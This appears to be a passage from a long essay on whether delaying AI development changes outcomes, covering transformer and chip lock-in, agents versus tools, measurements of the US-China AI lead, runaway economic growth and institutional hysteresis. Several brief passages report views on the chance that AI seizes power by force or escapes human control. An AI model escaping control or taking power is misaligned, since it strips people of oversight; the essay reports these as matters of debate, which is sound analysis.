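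Graphics chips changed this. Companies had designed them to draw the images in video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of calculations. Hooker reports that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and that another team did the same a year later with two cores and four graphics chips.

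Once researchers had moved to graphics chips, they looked for models that would use them well. Earlier language models processed text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a passage at once, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia later added circuits to its chips specifically for transformers, and programmers kept improving the software for the combination. These are increasing returns, as in Arthur's model.

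A rival design now starts at a disadvantage. If it needs 30 percent fewer calculations than a transformer for the same result but runs them at half the speed on existing chips, it takes 40 percent longer. On chips made for it, it would take 30 percent less time, but nobody will make those chips until the design has been proven.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that this disadvantage is real but can be overcome. Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba all released models that replace most of the transformer's attention layers, which compare words with one another, with layers that need less computation. The Chinese company MiniMax, however, used a less demanding form of attention in its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. It did so partly because the software for the less demanding form was less mature, which is consistent with Hooker's argument.

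The chips themselves may be easier to replace. Google trains its Gemini models on processors it designed, and Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them. But Google's processors also specialize in multiplying tables of numbers, so their success weakens Nvidia's position more than the transformer's.

Neural networks eventually succeeded, which determinists can cite as evidence that the hardware lottery only delayed a good idea. But historians can tell this story only about ideas that eventually found suitable hardware. Others may have been just as good and never found it, and nobody knows how many there are.

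Whether a pause would help rival designs depends on what it stops. If governments banned only the largest training runs, companies would keep selling access to existing transformers, and chipmakers would keep improving chips for them. Researchers could test other designs at small scale, but the ban would prevent the large runs that might convince anyone to switch. Such a pause would probably entrench the transformer. If the pause also slowed the sale of new AI chips, and governments paid for research on alternatives, other designs could have a better chance of competing.

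The length of a delay also matters. Hooker estimated that a new generation of chips takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. A six-week pause would therefore not help a design that needs its own hardware, but a ten-year pause would allow three or more generations of chips. Developing them would be worthwhile if the alternative designs had some advantage besides speed, such as being easier for researchers to inspect. Otherwise, the choice of design would make little difference to the destination.

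### Agents or tools

Companies can also choose whether to build agents, which do whole jobs alone, or tools, which help a person do them. The Mechanize founders call this a false choice because they expect tools to do well only until AI can work without help, after which agents will eventually outcompete them. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

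Drago agrees that tools are more useful than agents at present but thinks they could stay that way. Machines get cheaper as companies make and sell more of them, and he expects tools to have more customers than agents, since there are more workers than employers. He also hopes that an assistant trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person could do some work better than a general agent. But ordinary people can pay for tools only while they earn money, so he thinks that if agents replaced enough of them first, the market for tools might never recover.

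To test the learning argument with invented figures, suppose a job costs 60 when a person does it with a tool (30 for the person's time and 30 for the tool) and 100 when an agent does it. Each doubling of use cuts the cost of a tool or an agent by 20 percent but does not change the cost of the person's time. If the tool's cost stays at 30, agents become cheaper than a person with a tool once their use has grown about fivefold.

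Now suppose a pause holds back agents while the use of tools doubles five times. The tool's share of the cost falls to about 10, and the cost of the whole job falls to about 40. The use of agents would then have to grow about 17-fold to match that cost, which is harder than it would have been without the pause. But the person's time still costs 30, so agents become cheaper once their use has grown about 42-fold, however good the tools become.

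The example also leaves out that tools and agents can run on the same underlying models. If every improvement in tools made agents cheaper by the same proportion, an agent would cost 33 at the end of the pause and beat the tool immediately. A pause that allowed only tools would then have made agents easier to adopt afterward.

The founders' conclusion therefore depends on whether the person adds anything that a machine cannot. If customers value a human doctor's judgment or responsibility at more than the cost of the doctor's time, tools that assist doctors can permanently outcompete machines that replace them. A law requiring a person to make certain decisions would have the same effect, though countries without one might gain an economic advantage. The founders probably have the better argument in the long run for work like cleaning, where people care only about the result, but it is much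 less convincing for teaching, politics or the courts.

Drago also hopes that talented researchers will choose to work on tools. They are so scarce, he notes, that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars. Their choices could matter for a few years, but a company that loses one researcher will look for another, and the calculation about teams suggests that only a large exodus would change the date much.

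### What convergence leaves open

The case for convergence is strong for broad capabilities, such as machines that can do most human work, and weaker for the design of those machines. It implies little about who will control them. *Human agency at stake* separates automation, which it treats as inevitable, from decisions about where, how fast and for whose benefit people use it, which depend on who owns the technology.

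*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, draws a parallel with the end of the British Empire. Britain was going to lose its colonies, because a small country could not pay for a distant empire forever. The United States left early, while Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully. India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbors. All four became independent, as a determinist would have predicted, but their people live with very different results.

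Some determinists claim to predict institutions. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that how a society produces things shapes how it governs itself. Rice farmers need shared irrigation and so a larger authority, while wheat suits family farms. Governments that live off natural resources tend to neglect their citizens. By the same reasoning, governments will treat people worse if AI ends their dependence on human labor. This pressure would exist whether AI came in 2030 or 2040. A delay would change the result only if people used the time to build protections that could withstand the pressure, such as wider ownership of AI.

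Barnett's case against delay rests on inevitability and on a separate judgment about risk, which needs its own evidence. Replying to Kulveit, he wrote that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the chance that AI seizes power by force. He thinks that chance is low enough to accept for the sake of the billions of lives that faster medical progress could save.

One commenter on Kulveit's post argued that the date of AI's arrival matters much more if AI could escape human control, because the outcome then depends on how people build it the first time. If AI is an ordinary technology that stays under human control, people can correct their mistakes afterwards, so it makes less difference whether it arrives soon or a generation later.

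## How a delay changes who leads

Even if rival countries and companies are bound to build much the same AI, a delay can change which of them builds it first. If only the leader stops, its rivals may pass it. If everybody stops, the order may hold for a while, but during a long delay, slower changes such as the growth of a chip industry can affect who is ahead when work resumes.

### Measuring a lead

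People usually measure a lead by how many months ago the leader could first do what the follower can do now. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the American lead at about eight months.

CAISI also scored each model's ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a day after it. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

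The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them used questions that developers could not easily train on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate this kind of gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's figure covers only released models, so it leaves out any that companies are using privately.

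Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a smaller gap, averaging four months between January and May 2026. It counted a model as caught up if it plausibly matched an earlier leader, and the gap grew to six months when it required a strictly higher score. But Epoch compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but this is not the same as comparing China with the United States.

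*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested only hacking skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also did not expect the result to predict whether open models would match the large jumps closed models made in April.

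In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models at one kind of programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so about 20 times. These were a few preliminary tests of one skill, and the institutes did not translate the results into a lag in months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi judged the model at least four months behind overall and probably six. He added that "the months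 are denser now", because faster progress means models gain more ability in each one.

Later measurements don't show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months on hacking skills in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could widen to nine months as American rules tightened.

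China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at only about 3 percent. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports a similar 2.7 percent, based on ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 from a site where people compare two models' answers. Percentage differences in scores are hard to interpret. A 39-point difference on that kind of scale means that people prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time, and the 2.7 percent would change if the scale started from a different number. Neither percentage measures how long the follower would need to catch up.

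In late 2026, seven months is a reasonable rough figure for the American lead in the ability of released models. A country's lead in chips, robots or how widely its people use AI could be longer or shorter.

### When the leader stops alone

If the leader stops and the follower keeps advancing at the frontier's previous pace, the follower catches up once the pause has lasted as long as the lead. A leader that starts seven months ahead is still five and a half months ahead after a six-week pause, but five months behind after a 12-month pause. If the follower advances at only half that pace, it needs 14 months to catch up.

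Amodei relies on this arithmetic when he writes that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. His rule assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, which is doubtful. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another and so faces less wind. The laboratories train models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip and spies. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

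In a simple model, leaks close a tenth of the gap each month, the rate in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If the gap has been steady at seven months, leaks give the follower 0.7 months of progress every month, and its own research provides the other 0.3. When the leader stops, the follower catches up more and more slowly because it has less left to copy. The remaining lead after t months is 10e^(−t/10) − 3, which reaches zero after about 12 months. From then on, the follower advances only through its own research, at 0.3 months of progress per month.

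| Length of pause | Lead left if the follower keeps its old pace | Lead left if the follower depends on leaks | Lead left if both stop but leaks continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 4.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | level | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 17 months behind | 3.6 months behind | 0.6 months |

The result depends on how much progress the follower can make alone. If its own research supplied 0.6 months of progress per month instead of 0.3, and leaks supplied only the rest, it would catch up after about nine months. AI systems that help with research could raise the share it supplies itself, and a government that saw a chance to take the lead might move money and talent into the work.

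In this model, the lead also grows back after a pause. The leader is ahead because it has more chips, money and researchers, which a pause need not remove. If a six-month pause cuts the lead to 2.5 months, the lead recovers to about 4.8 months within seven months after work restarts. A short pause would therefore permanently change who leads only if something decisive happened while the lead was small.

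The United States could also slow down without stopping, for example by limiting the computing power that companies use. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the country's 16-fold advantage in computing power for training would give it a 13-month lead without distillation, which cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months before distillation. If American companies gave up half their computing power, the lead would fall to about five months, and if they gave up three quarters, to about three. These figures assume that distillation would still halve the lead. If it always removed 6.5 months, giving up three quarters would eliminate the lead. The estimate is second-hand, but it helps explain why ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to shrink the American lead and probably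 not eliminate it.

Delaying the release of finished models has a different effect. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by following American ones, and the Americans keep each new model private for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap may stay the same or widen. But China would seem to the public to be catching up, because the best American models would be hidden. The delay gives testers more time with each model, but it does not slow the development of models that companies use internally.

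These arguments suggest that a pause by one country would be less risky than Amodei's rule implies, although nobody has tried one. They may still not persuade a government. Zilan Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research center GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever seems large enough, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against slowing down.

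### Companies

Companies are much closer together in AI ability than countries are. On Epoch's index of AI ability, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's best model in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went ahead 23 days later, Google retook the lead in February 2026, and OpenAI took it back two weeks after that. Most of these margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so at times it was unclear which company was ahead.

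A domestic rival is likely to pass a company that pauses alone for a few months. If a government makes all its companies stop, they are more likely to keep their ranking, but the pause reduces the country's lead over its foreign rivals. A company's lead may also matter less than a country's because its researchers can take what they know to a domestic competitor, while American researchers are much less likely to move to a Chinese laboratory.

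### When everyone stops

A joint pause protects the leader from being overtaken, but its lead may still shrink. In the last column of the table, both countries stop research as agreed, but existing knowledge continues to leak. A seven-month lead shrinks to about two months after one year and is nearly gone after two.

The terms of the agreement also affect the result. If it freezes all frontier work, the follower can catch up only through leaks. If it caps AI capability and the leader is already at the cap, the follower may keep working until it gets there too. On the figures above, that takes about a year, and the two countries would be level when frontier work resumes.

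Verification matters because a follower that cheated would gain as much as if the leader had stopped alone. On the same figures, a leader seven months ahead would have about a year to discover the cheating before it lost first place, and a leader two months ahead would have about five months. A large lead therefore makes an agreement safer to enter, but a long agreement tends to erode the lead. A government that expects this may prefer to sign while it is still well ahead, or to insist on inspections that detect cheating within weeks.

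### Chips, energy and talent

Over a decade, copying would matter less than the resources each country could build up. The United States now has a large advantage in computing power, and Chinese companies depend on American technology for much of theirs, as 80,000 Hours argues in *China's AI runs on American chips*. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China to preserve this advantage, but they are leaky. Heffernan describes accusations that Moonshot trained its models partly on restricted chips in other countries, such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Ahmed reports that the gap might widen, partly because of new limits on renting chips abroad.

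Export controls may help the leader more over two years than over 20. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have a strong reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers and experience. But these chipmakers still lack ASML's most advanced machines, and Nielsen estimates that only a very long delay would give them time to copy the machines. The Institute for Progress attributes a 13-month advantage to the gap in computing power, and that advantage would disappear if China closed the whole gap.

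Spending does not yet point that way. Heffernan cites a projection that five large American companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, at perhaps 80 percent a year versus 76 percent. At those rates the American companies would still be spending almost seven times as much after five years. Such growth can't continue for long, so the later ratio depends on who can keep investing when it slows. The figures also combine chips for training with buildings and equipment for serving customers, and do not show how much computing power each dollar buys.

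China has advantages of its own. It is adding electricity for data centers quickly, according to Heffernan, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there. 80,000 Hours notes that more and more of them are staying in China to work. However, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors fund AI in the hope of future profits, a long halt could hurt American companies more, since they depend more heavily on that money. A government-funded program might cope better with a decade without new models to sell.

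These changes would be slow even if they favored China, and a delay could equally favor the United States or its allies. Other countries might also use the time to develop strong AI industries, as several do in the AI 2040 scenario. The longer the delay, the less reliably today's ranking predicts who will lead when it ends.

### How a small lead could become permanent

Who leads in AI on a given date could matter permanently if leadership stops changing hands. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, the philosopher William MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement and its abilities grow faster and faster. A small lead could then soon become a decisive advantage. Even if power does not end up with a very small group, he expects one country or alliance to become far more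 powerful than all the others. He also thinks that whether this is the United States or China would affect the value of the long-run future, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it, and describes his conclusions as tentative.

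He starts from the premise that ordinary growth does not produce this result. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. AI that can do all mental and physical work could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AIs and robots. These would add to its labor force and produce more output to spend in the same way, so the growth rate would keep rising.

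Davidson represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. A country's growth rate is proportional to its output. For example, using invented figures, if k is 0.001, a country with an output of 60 initially grows by 6 percent a year and one with an output of 40 by 4 percent.

| Year | Output of larger country | Output of smaller country | Larger country's share |
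|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation makes the larger country's output infinite after 16 years and eight months, which is impossible. Growth must slow at some point as technology reaches its limits. Davidson thinks that before it slows, growth could become fast enough for one country to pull away, which would require output to double every couple of years. He finds it plausible that output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

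A head start works the same way as greater size. Suppose two countries each start with an output of 50 and an initial growth rate of 10 percent, but one begins this kind of growth a year before the other. When the first has been growing for 9.9 years, its output is 5,000 and the other's is about 455, so the first has 92 percent of the total. If a pause had let the other country start a year before the first, their positions would be reversed.

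Davidson first considers whether trade might prevent this. Countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of the world's output, like the United States, could not outgrow a bloc with the other three quarters. It would need more than half. Davidson thinks AI might raise the American share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent. A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the share to 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

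No country can make everything it needs. Cutting off trade might require the United States to rediscover what the Dutch chip-machine makers know. In Davidson's example, a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but the leader's share stays above half and keeps growing. If output were doubling every year or faster, growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could instead separate from other economies gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

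He takes a third objection, that technology spreads, much more seriously. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting methods that others had invented. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing at the time of use, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can take apart robots and chips to learn how they work. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so an American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots that stay in Germany. To prevent all this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks an alliance might block sales to authoritarian rivals, and a small group that had seized power in the leading country might block sales to everyone.

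Finally, members of a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might worry that some of them would be excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal partners excluded the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim unowned resources, such as those in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of the world's output claimed 90 percent of the solar system, it would keep that share even after other countries matched its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with only 60 percent of output could claim more than that share.

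He also considers whether a company could do the same. Suppose it briefly had a monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquired $1 trillion of machines and buildings. If these could build copies of themselves and doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. Davidson had estimated that machines would double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later judged faster doubling more plausible because he thought the relevant AI would be more advanced than AGI. He still considers it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, because it would also have to keep its government from intervening.

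### Doubts about runaway leads

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth so much. If they are right, a lead in AI is worth far less. In an economy that grows steadily by 10 percent a year, a country seven months ahead is only about 6 percent richer than the country behind it. A delay that changed who led would then make some people richer and others poorer, but it wouldn't decide who controlled the future.

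How long a lead lasts also depends on how easily others can copy the leader's technology. In reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter on LessWrong argued that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did the research, because no people would know the important secrets. The commenter thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument assumes that AIs are easier to keep from leaking than people are. Before that stage, copying could still shorten a lead, because laboratories employ thousands of people and sell their models to the public.

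In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from a general technology by spreading it through their whole economies than by being first to develop it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power partly because it had many mechanical engineers who could bring new manufacturing methods into ordinary factories. If AI follows this pattern, the number of firms that use it well matters more than a seven-month lead in the best model. A pause at the frontier would then shift the contest to adoption, where China's cheap, downloadable models might do well. But earlier technologies could not do research, so the comparison weakens if AI starts to automate invention.

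Leadership can also pass to different people inside the same country. The United States might lead both before and after a four-year delay, but with a different president, different company heads and new laws on who may direct the AI systems. Measurements of the gap between countries don't capture this. It might matter more than a change in which country leads, since the most determined leader Davidson describes is a group that has taken over its own government.

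### Whose lead would be better

People who want to protect the present order can point out that the leading companies work in a democracy, where courts, journalists and elections limit what they and the government can do. MacAskill suggests that if the United States led the AI transition and built its liberal ideas into lasting institutions, the people who wrote its constitution would have shaped the distant future much as they wished. Chinese companies also publish their best models more freely, and AISI warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model or restore its safeguards once others have downloaded it. On this view, a pause by the United States alone is especially dangerous because it rewards whoever refuses to stop. The argument is weaker if American institutions might not survive the transition, as Kokotajlo fears.

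A delay might allow better leaders to emerge. Today's leaders got ahead by moving fast in a contest that does little to reward caution. During a joint delay, voters could replace a reckless government, countries with stronger safeguards could build up their own AI industries, and a dictatorship might reform. But worse governments could also come to power, and nobody can reliably predict which will happen over ten years. Hoping for better leaders is most reasonable when the delay has a definite purpose, such as passing laws that bind whoever wins the next election.

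A wider spread of power may be better than either. MacAskill argues that competition between countries and ideologies has been an important source of change, and that moral progress often depends on having to answer people who disagree. A world dictator would not face that pressure. The people most likely to become dictators also tend to be unusually cruel and manipulative, so he expects their rule to be worse than an average person's. If several powers had similar strength, people with different moral views could also bargain, and each could get much of what they want.

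The disadvantage is that more countries and companies would have dangerous systems, and a close race gives each of them a reason to neglect safety. The two years of joint delay in the table, which cut a seven-month lead to less than one month, would look like a loss to someone who trusts the leader and a benefit to someone who fears a single winner. The benefit might not last, because the old leader's lead would begin to grow again after the restart if it still had more chips. An agreement meant to spread power would therefore also have to share computing power or keep limits in place.

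## Institutional hysteresis and delays that do not end

A government may deliberately keep limits in place after a pause, but a pause can also have lasting effects that nobody chose. Companies may not be able to easily restart what they stopped, and officials may keep powers they took for the pause. This is called hysteresis, the failure of a system to return to its former state after the force that moved it is gone.

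The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in the early 1880s for the behavior of magnets. A steel bar inside a coil of wire becomes magnetic when a current runs through the coil, and it keeps much of its magnetism after the current is switched off. Removing the cause does not undo the effect, and demagnetizing the bar requires a current in the opposite direction. How much magnetism remains depends on the material; soft iron, for example, loses nearly all of it.

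### Unemployment that stayed high

Economists borrowed the idea in the 1980s to explain why European unemployment had stayed high. Most of them had assumed that unemployment rises above a "natural" rate in a recession and then falls back. Blanchard and Summers (1986) pointed out in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* that it had not fallen back in Europe. Between the 1960s and 1985, unemployment rose from an average of 1.9 percent to 12 percent in Britain, and from 0.8 percent to 8.4 percent in West Germany. American unemployment also jumped in the early 1980s, reaching 9.7 percent in 1982, but it fell to 7.3 percent by 1985.

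Blanchard and Summers considered several ways a temporary shock could have lasting effects. Firms might have closed factories in the recession, leaving nowhere to put new workers. The two economists doubted this, because many countries reached full employment soon after the Second World War despite having lost much of their civilian equipment. Unemployed people might also have lost their skills or retired early, which the economists thought explained part of the problem.

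Blanchard and Summers's "Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem" explains persistent unemployment mainly by who takes part in setting wages. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and a recession cuts the number to 90. The ten who lost their jobs no longer have a say in wages. When demand recovers, the remaining 90 bargain for higher pay instead of the return of their former colleagues, so employment stays at 90 after the recession ends.

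In the strict sense, hysteresis means that none of the effect of a temporary shock fades. Blanchard and Summers use the word more loosely, for effects that fade very slowly. In British data going back to 1890, about 93 percent of any departure from average unemployment carried over to the next year. At that rate, a rise of 5 percentage points would still be 2.4 points after ten years and about 0.6 after 30. This is simplified, because they found that unemployment mostly moved in rare, large steps, but it shows how far the two senses differ. British unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent by 2001.

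A strong push in the other direction can work faster. American unemployment dropped sharply in 1939 and 1940, which Blanchard and Summers attribute mainly to rising demand. Hysteresis can also preserve a benefit. In 1950, American women old enough to have worked during the war were more likely to be in the labor force than prewar trends predicted, while younger women were not.

By David's definition, strict hysteresis is a kind of path dependence, because past shocks change where the process can end up. But the order of the shocks need not matter. If unemployment simply accumulates past shocks, a 3-point rise and a 1-point fall leave it 2 points higher in either order. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, by contrast, the same people arriving in a different order can produce a different winner. Hysteresis also doesn't require rival options or chance.

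For AI, path dependence concerns what changes if superintelligence arrives after an election instead of before it. Hysteresis is the persistence of a pause's effects after the pause is lifted.

### Why political arrangements stick

Political institutions are especially likely to show hysteresis. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that they have increasing returns, so each year under an arrangement makes it harder to leave.

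One reason is that people in politics can achieve little alone. Joining a new party or campaign is worthwhile only if many others join, so people back the groups they expect others to back, which gives established groups an advantage over new ones. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of American associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed that large for at least 50 years and 10 were still that large a century or more after their founding, so persistence was common but far from certain.

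Laws also bind people who dislike them, and few citizens can escape a bad law the way a worker can leave a bad employer, so they adapt to it. They learn the skills it rewards and build organizations around it, which gives them something to lose if it changes. Officials can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favor. A small advantage can grow this way until opponents stop trying, and the inequality of power is then harder to see because nobody is openly fighting over it.

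Mistakes are also hard to recognize. A firm that makes a bad product loses money, but a ministry with a bad policy gets no signal that clear. The policy's results may take years to appear and have many causes, and people tend to notice the evidence that fits what they already believe.

Even when officials see the mistake, they may have little reason to correct it. Suppose replacing a bad licensing system costs 10 units now and saves 3 units a year for ten years. The reform is worth making, but a politician who faces an election in two years will see only 6 units of savings by then. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, reportedly declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

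Lawmakers often make change difficult on purpose. Some want to stop their rivals from undoing their work after the next election. Others bind themselves, because people put little trust in a promise that is easy to break. Pierson's example is a monarch who accepts parliament's control over taxes. The economy grows faster because subjects no longer fear that he will seize what they earn.

Governments can sometimes force everyone to switch at once, as when Britain adopted the metric system. Pierson regards this as a modest exception, because switching was a small burden for each person and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it together. His argument explains why political arrangements tend to last, but we need evidence to predict how long any one of them will last.

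### Peru's forced labor and the dispute over persistence

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) is one of the best-known attempts to measure the lasting effects of institutions. The mita was a system of forced labor that the Spanish government ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 until it abolished the system in 1812. More than 200 Indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica.

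Dell compared only districts on either side of one stretch of the mita boundary in southern Peru. Comparing all mita districts with all others would be misleading, because officials chose high places near the mines, which might be poor for other reasons. Altitude and ethnic makeup are statistically the same on both sides of this stretch, and tax and population records from just before 1573 show no difference either. Only communities on one side sent men, and each sent the same share.

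Dell estimates from a 2001 survey that the mita still lowered household consumption in the affected districts by about 25 percent. She also estimates that it raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points. She attributes these effects to other institutions that the mita shaped and that outlasted it. To keep workers available for the mines, colonial officials restricted large private estates inside the mita area. Communal landholding prevailed there until Peru abolished it without giving peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Outside the area, landowners with secure titles and political connections lobbied for roads. Peru broke up their estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets.

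The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that most studies of this kind have found anything. Neighboring places resemble each other, so 250 towns do not provide 250 independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns scattered over a map and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. Nearby towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. A common statistical method still found a seemingly significant link in 38 percent of the simulations, when it should have done so in about 5 percent.

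Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 published persistence studies, using a method that allows for regional trends and similarity between neighboring places. Only two of the results remained significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at 10 percent. In Dell's case, adding only a smooth trend in latitude and longitude raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.321. With that trend included, a result at least as strong as hers would appear about a third of the time even if the mita had no effect. They stress that they tested only one leading result from each study, and that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

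Hans-Joachim Voth, an economic historian who has written such studies himself, had already replied to an earlier version of Kelly's critique in *Persistence* (Voth 2020). He argues that economists have standard corrections for this problem and that Kelly picked the outcomes that made studies look weakest. For example, Voth's work with Nico Voigtländer links medieval massacres of Jews to anti-Semitism in the same German towns between the world wars. It used five measures, but Kelly tested only the Nazi vote in 1928. Voth says Kelly's own method gives a p-value of 2 percent for attacks on synagogues in 1938.

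This defends one study well, but later work has weakened Voth's claim that the standard corrections are enough. In *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, Müller and Watson (2024) found that when neighboring places resemble each other strongly enough, regressions still produce false positives even with the usual corrections. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) describes software that Voth has since helped write to test for the problem. Both sides now accept that the problem is real and mainly dispute which findings survive it.

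Comparing districts across the mita boundary lets Dell avoid obvious differences between regions, but it cannot rule out that neighboring districts on one side are poor for a shared reason unrelated to the mita. Her account of how the mita could have lasting effects is plausible and rests partly on historical records, but the 25 percent figure is much less certain.

Voth also describes cases in which persistence ended. Many Roman towns in Britain collapsed after the legions left, and when towns grew again, people more often chose sites that ships could reach. French towns survived, and many stayed on the worse sites the Romans had chosen. Voth concludes that nobody has yet worked out when persistence lasts and when it ends.

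### A pause that ended and a decline that did not

A narrower question about delaying AI is whether people who stop developing a technology can start again. Genetic engineering and nuclear power are very different precedents.

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of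 medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Very little was lost in the meantime, because the same researchers kept working in the same laboratories on neighboring problems and could resume as soon as they had permission. The biotechnology company Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. Some limits lasted longer. The guidelines at first banned the release of engineered organisms outdoors, and the first authorized American release of engineered bacteria came only in 1987, after a lawsuit. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976, just after the NIH had allowed them, and let them resume early in 1977.

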